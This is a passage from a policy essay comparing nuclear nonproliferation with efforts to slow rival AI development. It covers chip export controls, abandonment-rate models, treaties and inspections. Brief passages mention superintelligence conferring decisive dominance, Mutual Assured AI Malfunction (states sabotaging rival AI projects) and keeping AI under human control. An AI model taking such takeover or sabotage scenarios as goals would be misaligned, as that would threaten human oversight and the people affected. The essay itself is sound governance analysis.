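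The studies also have too few programs to reliably detect even a large effect of delay. Suppose that delay doubles the abandonment rate, which would be a very large effect, and that outsiders heavily obstructed half of all programs and hardly obstructed the rest. A researcher would need about 65 abandonments, by a standard formula for such studies, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The loosest count has 27 abandonments, and Hymans's has six. Outsiders actually interfered with most of the programs that began after 1970, so there is hardly any unobstructed group for comparison. A study that found no effect of delay would therefore be weak evidence that delay has none.

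Secrecy makes the sample biased as well as small. A government that explored building a bomb and quietly stopped may never appear in any list of nuclear programs, and such governments were probably the easiest to discourage. If de Klerk had not disclosed South Africa's program, analysts might still be arguing about whether the country had ever finished a weapon.

Reverse causation is harder to correct for than either of these. Hymans argues that leaders lose interest because their programs are going badly, and that analysts who blame slow progress on a lack of commitment mistake the effect for the cause. If he is right, frustration does end programs, which supports efforts to cause it from outside. But a leader may also lose interest first and then let the work slow down, which would produce the same pattern in the data. Most programs probably involve some of each.

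Another bias makes delay look less effective than it is. Outsiders work hardest to stop the programs that frighten them most, and those tend to belong to determined governments that are making progress. Programs that face heavy obstruction will therefore be abandoned less often, much as the sickest patients receive the most medicine and still die more often. We do not know whether this bias is larger than the one that makes delay look good.

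The best evidence would come from delays unrelated to how much a government wanted the bomb. The UN sanctions on Libya come close, because they held up Khan's shipments but were imposed over an airliner bombing. Gaddafi kept the program going for another six years after the first complete centrifuges arrived, so the delay did not by itself lead him to stop. A researcher would need dozens of cases like this to estimate how often such delays lead governments to stop.

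## Whether slowing AI rivals could work the same way

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. A company needs thousands of them to train a leading AI model, and China can't yet make enough of its own, so the chips matter to AI much as centrifuges and reprocessing plants mattered to the bomb. Defenders of the controls mostly expect them to slow Chinese AI rather than end it. In the nuclear cases, delay could become prevention only if someone in the delayed country decided to stop before finishing a bomb, and it is harder to say what stopping would mean for AI.

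### Who might slow whom, and what they would give up

The United States' effort to slow China is the largest, but companies obstruct each other too. OpenAI and Anthropic try to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. Governments also want to keep dangerous abilities from criminals and terrorists. In October 2026 China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). China could also slow the United States, because it refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths (Graylin and Rosenwasser, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, 2026).

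No government is likely to give up AI the way Libya gave up its centrifuges, because AI has uses across the economy. The nearest precedent is Argentina and Brazil, which renounced nuclear explosions but kept enrichment. An AI developer could similarly renounce certain systems, such as those above an agreed level of ability or those that improve themselves without human direction.

The Beijing company Moonshot AI did something like this on a small scale in October 2026, when it gave up part of one ability in a new model and carried on developing the rest. The model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. Moonshot said it had removed hacking material from the training data because it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company kept the model's general coding skills and described it as its most capable open-weight model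 in the three-trillion-parameter class, a measure of size.

### What the chip controls have done

The U.S. chip controls began a month before ChatGPT appeared. Chris McGuire, who worked on them in the Biden White House, defended them in the 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, in a debate with the writer Sebastian Mallaby. Officials expected AI models to keep improving as developers used more computing power. They also knew that five companies, all in the United States or allied countries, made most of the equipment for producing advanced chips. Because chipmakers everywhere depended on American technology, Washington could claim authority over chips that foreign companies designed and built.

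American policy has since wavered, as it did toward Pakistan. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, reversed itself in July, and agreed in December to allow sales of the more powerful H200.

Chinese companies also got around the controls, some by smuggling chips and others by renting computing power abroad. When McGuire spoke, a Chinese company could legally train a model entirely on an American company's cloud. In July 2026 the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had acquired servers containing banned Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand. He also accused it of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House.

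A new American rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work among them. Data centers that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear that buyers will pass them on. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

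The best Chinese models are nevertheless only months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched an open model's score on a combined index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no open model had overtaken it in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar estimate from Mozilla. Bloomberg Intelligence, which compared performance instead of dates, put the Chinese shortfall at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

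The gap can be wider for a particular skill. In July, British and American government testers gave Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, an overall score of 32.2 percent for hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). One of their tests measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). All of these comparisons leave out models that companies have kept private.

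The size of the gap does not show how much delay the controls caused. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the gap narrowed during three years of restrictions, which may have pushed China to build cheaper and more self-sufficient AI. But without the controls, China might have caught up completely. McGuire points out that Chinese companies themselves say a shortage of computing power holds them back. To measure the delay, we would need to know how fast the work would have gone without interference, as with South Korea's bomb program.

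The most direct evidence of delay comes from anonymous people familiar with two Chinese companies' plans, cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had meant to release its flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed that date, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas, which has not happened. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, as a partial substitute, and says its new design lets it perform as well as models about three to four times its size.

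### The model with months in place of years

To apply the simple model of abandonment to AI, suppose a company or country is one year from building a system that others want to prevent, and that obstruction adds six months, the delay taken from Moonshot's forecast. The table shows how the chance that the developer gives up before finishing depends on the yearly abandonment rate. The rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured one for AI.

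| Yearly abandonment rate | Chance of abandonment, 1 year left | Chance after a 6-month delay | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 7% | 2 |
| 0.2 | 18% | 26% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 53% | 13 |
| 0.8 | 55% | 70% | 15 |
| 2 | 86% | 95% | 9 |

A rate of 0.05 is near the rough figure for the seven nuclear states, and at that rate a six-month delay hardly matters. Outsiders would have to delay the rival by about three years to gain as much as they would from six months at a rate of 0.5. With one year left, a six-month delay adds at most about 15 percentage points at any constant rate.

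These figures treat the delay as a single interruption. If Moonshot's releases came once a year instead of twice, a system two releases away would take two years instead of one. The gain would then be about 5 points at the low rate and 24 at a rate of 0.5. A lasting slowdown is therefore worth more than a one-time delay, provided the developer does not speed up again.

A country also has several AI companies. China had at least four serious developers in 2026: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI. If each gave up independently at a rate of 0.5 per year, the chance that all four would do so within a year is about 2 percent, and a six-month delay would raise that only to 8 percent. In practice, the four would influence one another, and the Chinese government could order them all to stop. But discouraging one company does little if its engineers and customers can move to another. To prevent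 a whole country from building a system, outsiders would probably have to persuade its government.

Obstruction can also cause resentment that makes the rival less likely to stop. A six-month delay lengthens the remaining time by half, from 12 months to 18. If obstruction also reduces the rival's chance of stopping in any given month by more than a third, the rival becomes less likely to abandon its program than if outsiders had done nothing.

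### What could make stopping more likely

A serious incident might change minds fastest. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Zaidi and Dafoe, describes how governments in the years around Hiroshima seriously discussed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Such ideas would normally have seemed naive, and the Cold War ended the discussion within a few years. A shock can also make a country want a bomb even more, as India's 1974 test did in Pakistan. Similarly, a country that suffered an AI-assisted attack might want stronger AI to defend itself.

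An agreement could raise the rate more deliberately. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose a version of the NPT for AI that would limit the spread of advanced systems, set rules for their use and share the benefits. Scharre and Lamberth suggest narrower limits for military AI, covering specific abilities that both sides want to restrict and can check.

Timing matters more than the average rate. Suppose the rate stayed at 0.05 for the original year and then rose to 0.5 because talks had begun to succeed. The six added months would raise the chance of abandonment by 21 points, compared with 2 points if the rate had stayed at 0.05. Delay would help most if it kept a dangerous system unfinished until an agreement was nearly ready. If the talks began two years later, the same delay would do almost nothing.

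The chip controls themselves give China little reason to stop. The six governments that gave up nuclear weapons or programs each expected to gain something from their opponents in return. McGuire says the controls aim to keep the largest possible lead over China. Under that policy, China would not regain access to the chips even if Moonshot or the Chinese government accepted limits. The H200 sales could have served as a reward for restraint, but McGuire saw no coherent strategy behind them. Libya also had little to gain from stopping while Washington still wanted to remove Gaddafi, and it kept trying to get a bomb.

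RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory to examine whether Washington and Beijing will race or cooperate. Either might race for fear that the other will gain a decisive advantage by developing artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. RAND argues that the two could cooperate if both decide that the dangers of racing outweigh the advantage of being first. Slowing one side does not by itself change either government's view of those dangers.

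### Would it pass the tests of prevention?

The first test is whether a political change comes during the added time. Taiwan's second program was unfinished when a new president took over in 1988, but by then outsiders had obstructed Taiwan's nuclear work for more than a decade. If leaders change every eight years on average, a six-month delay will include a change about one time in sixteen. Applying the test also requires a completion date, and to set one for AI, people would first have to agree which ability they wanted to prevent and how to tell when a system had it.

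A decision to stop would also be hard to make permanent. South Africa could melt down its bomb cores and put the uranium under inspection, but a company that deletes an AI model can keep a copy on a few disks. Its engineers would remember how they trained it, and its data centers could return to the work quickly. Mallaby notes that once users have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can take it back or switch it off when one of them uses it in an attack. One release could therefore undo everything a government had gained by stopping for years.

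The last test, that the motive does not return, looks the hardest to meet. South Africa lost its reason for having a bomb when Cuban troops left Angola. AI offers both profit and military strength, so peace between the United States and China would remove only part of the motive. A narrower promise not to build models that help strangers make biological weapons might last longer, because few governments or companies have much to gain from such a model. McGuire thinks preventing one is in every government's interest.

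### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison for three reasons. The first is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb, whereas most uses of AI will be commercial or will support armies in roles other than weapons. This is a strong objection to asking anyone to give up AI as a whole, but a weaker one to limiting particular systems, because Brazil kept its reactors and centrifuges while renouncing nuclear explosives.

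They also argue that AI has no input that suppliers can reliably keep from others. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to a bomb's uranium or plutonium, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them into China. Better algorithms can also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it.

Uranium was not always easy to withhold, and South Africa and Libya both had plenty. Outsiders mostly blocked equipment, which some buyers smuggled or made themselves. Buyers could get around limits on AI chips in the same ways, though for now chips may be harder to copy than centrifuges. But a stolen AI model is ready to use, while Pakistan still needed years of work after it had a stolen centrifuge design.

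Their third objection matters most for delay. A state either has a bomb or it doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes how other countries treat that state, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. A government whose bomb is five years late has spent heavily and got little, so it may quit out of frustration or because of the cost. Delay puts less pressure on an AI company to give up, because a company that is six months late can still sell its earlier models to help pay for the next. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could give its first owner a lasting advantage and so make the value of AI more like that of a bomb, though in 2025 they called the concept unproven.

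Hatz replies to such objections that an analogy can be useful even when the things compared differ. Nuclear history supplies ideas such as deterrence, which help people describe how AI rivals might behave, and its radical early proposals make ambitious plans for AI easier to discuss. It also provides warnings, such as the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan, in which the United States proposed that an international body control dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and they expect rivals to reject AI proposals that would also lock in one country's lead.

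Hatz also reports the limits of this method. Researchers cannot rerun history to see what would have happened if governments had chosen differently, and there has been only one nuclear age to study. The seven states are separate cases, but they all dealt with the same technology and mostly with the same superpower.

### Falling costs and home-grown chips

Controls weaken over time even when nobody changes them. Sytsma (2026) models this for the research institute RAND in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*. In the model, each actor compares what an AI capability is worth to it with what it would cost to get. Once a leading developer has demonstrated the capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as chips and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth having than the authorities are willing to tolerate, and the authorities have more of them to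 watch. Eventually, enforcement may become too burdensome to sustain.

Export controls and rules on cloud access raise the cost again, but only for a time. A simple calculation, separate from Sytsma's model, shows why. If the cost of a capability halves every year and controls double it, an actor that could have afforded it in 2027 has to wait until 2028. A two-year delay would require controls that make the capability four times as expensive, and a three-year delay eight times. Controls matter most to actors who are close to deciding that the capability is worth its price. In Sytsma's framework, authorities can lengthen the window by choosing enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises.

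McGuire argues almost the reverse, that the controls hurt China more over time, because each new leading model needs more computing power than the last and China can't increase its supply fast enough. He estimates that in 2026 Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce at most 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia. By his account, Nvidia's best chip is about five times as good as Huawei's and, judging by Huawei's own plans, will be 17 times as good in two years. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough computing power to train a leading model in a reasonable time, unless the United States sells it more.

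Both can be right, because Sytsma is concerned with reproducing an existing ability and McGuire with keeping up with the leader. China could fall further behind the best American models and still reach every dangerous ability those models have today. A policy meant to preserve an American lead would then have succeeded, but one meant to keep China from acquiring a particular ability would only have delayed it. McGuire concedes part of this, since he expects better algorithms to keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires. He also says that small open models that could do serious harm on a personal computer would make for a "really scary world".

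The controls have probably strengthened China's determination to make its own chips. After Washington approved limited sales of H200 chips, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying them. The H200 was better than domestic chips, but Beijing wanted to create demand for Chinese ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China isn't putting a race to artificial general intelligence ahead of all its other goals. Beijing may equally have chosen to accept slower progress now so that foreigners can't interrupt it later. Argentina made a similar choice when it began enriching its own uranium after the United States restricted supplies.

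If McGuire's estimate is right, the policy has not yet replaced what the controls took away. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Mallaby that a data center can make up for weaker chips by using more. McGuire agrees but says that Huawei can't make enough. Chinese factories have trouble producing large AI chips without defects, and they can't freely buy the equipment that would help. Denying a country technology can make it try harder without making it succeed quickly. Libya tried for 33 years without getting a nuclear weapon, but China has far better engineers and more money.

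A Chinese chip industry would also be harder for outsiders to influence. A company that trains its models on rented American chips depends on a supplier that can cut it off, and McGuire acknowledges that some officials saw this as a reason to allow such rentals. Mallaby doubts that the supplier would know which customers were Chinese. The November rule should make these customers easier to find, but it may also drive them to data centers in China, where Americans can't see their work. American pressure had a similar effect on Brazil, which turned from German plants under international inspection to its own secret centrifuges.

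### Guarantees and inspections between AI rivals

South Korea could give up its reprocessing plant because American troops defended the country. No stronger state could offer China or the United States the same protection, so a guarantee between them would have to take another form. Each could promise not to use AI to attack the other's nuclear forces or power grid, but neither would have much reason to believe a promise it couldn't check. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Hatz discusses, propose relying on threats instead. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each power would know the other could sabotage its AI projects if it tried to gain complete dominance. This might deter a sudden bid for superintelligence, but fear of attack has also given states a reason to build weapons faster and hide them better.

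The United States has more to offer smaller countries. Another proposal in Hatz's review, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", would share the benefits of AI with participating states that regulated its most advanced forms, and would restrict supplies to states that stayed out. This resembles the bargain in the NPT, which promised members help with civilian nuclear power. Such a bargain depends on the supplier keeping its word. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two most capable models. The company couldn't quickly tell its users' nationalities, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government later reversed the order, but Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the episode taught other countries not to depend on American AI. Park Chung-hee drew a similar lesson about depending on the United States when American troops began to leave South Korea.

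The best precedent for inspection is the arrangement in which Argentine and Brazilian inspectors check each other's plants. Inspectors for an AI treaty would probably begin with chips. Baker, another author in Hatz's review, thinks a focus on chips could make checking such a treaty about as hard as checking past nuclear treaties, if governments prepare the methods and institutions in advance. Inspectors could count chips in large data centers and compare the totals with manufacturers' records, much as the IAEA used production records to check South Africa's uranium. But a hidden data center is harder to detect than a hidden plutonium store, because chips don't give off radiation. Inspectors would also have to tell forbidden training from ordinary commercial work on the same machines.

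Each side would worry about exposing its secrets too. Ding, also in Hatz's review, studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that sharing more complex technology required close technical work and considerable trust. McGuire recalls a successful example, in which the United States quietly cooperated with Moscow on permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a stolen weapon. Each government wanted the other's bombs to be safe from thieves, even though the two were aiming them at each other. American and Chinese developers might likewise share ways to prevent model theft before either accepts a limit on building models.

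Slowing China could make such an agreement harder to reach. Brazil became willing to freeze its nuclear position only after it had caught up with Argentina in enrichment, and Boudreaux and colleagues trace the NPT to a time when both superpowers had become vulnerable to each other. On this evidence, Beijing is more likely to accept joint limits if it is close to Washington than if the limits would keep it behind. But a small gap may also make a reckless final sprint more likely. Stafford and colleagues, whose model combines an arms race with a race to invent something, find that risk is especially high when competitors are evenly matched.

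McGuire doubts that China would have honored a joint regime. He says its officials believe the United States used arms control to defeat the Soviet Union, and he thinks sharing control of AI would be riskier than keeping a large American lead. Mallaby had just returned from China, where he found academics and company leaders debating how to keep AI under human control. He argues that treating China as the enemy ruled out its help against terrorists and other small groups. China did not join the NPT until 1992, more than twenty years after the treaty took effect. That is discouraging for anyone who needs an agreement within a six-month delay, but it also shows that Beijing's position on such treaties can change.

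### What delay can achieve if nobody stops

Delay can be useful even if nobody gives up on acquiring a dangerous ability or using it to attack. If the ability reaches criminals a year later, software companies have another year to repair the flaws they would exploit. Sytsma recommends using the time this way, and focusing on whatever else a person needs to turn an AI capability into harm. For a biological weapon, that might include laboratory equipment and materials, which could stay scarce after the AI model has become cheap.

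Delay could also give a leading developer time for safety research, but only if it is willing to use its lead that way. A company three months ahead can spend up to three months on testing before a rival catches up. If it uses the whole lead to build a more powerful model, slowing the rival does not improve safety. Ord, also in Hatz's review, warns against leaving safety research until just before a powerful system arrives. Soviet spies got key ideas out of the Manhattan Project despite its strict security, and Ord expects AI secrets to leak as well, which would keep rivals close behind and leave little time for research. Stafford and colleagues add that safety work can increase the danger if it makes developers confident enough to release immature systems sooner.

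Negotiators can also use the time, and they can succeed without anyone giving up AI. They might agree on warnings after accidents, or on keeping certain models off the public internet. Horowitz and Kahn prefer agreements of this kind, modeled on the bodies that set common rules for aviation and telecommunications. Mallaby wants the United States and China to restrict powerful open-weight models together, since a ban by one would leave the other's models available to everyone. China's draft controls on hacking tools and Moonshot's decision to remove training data suggest some interest in such limits in China, even as its companies continue to compete.
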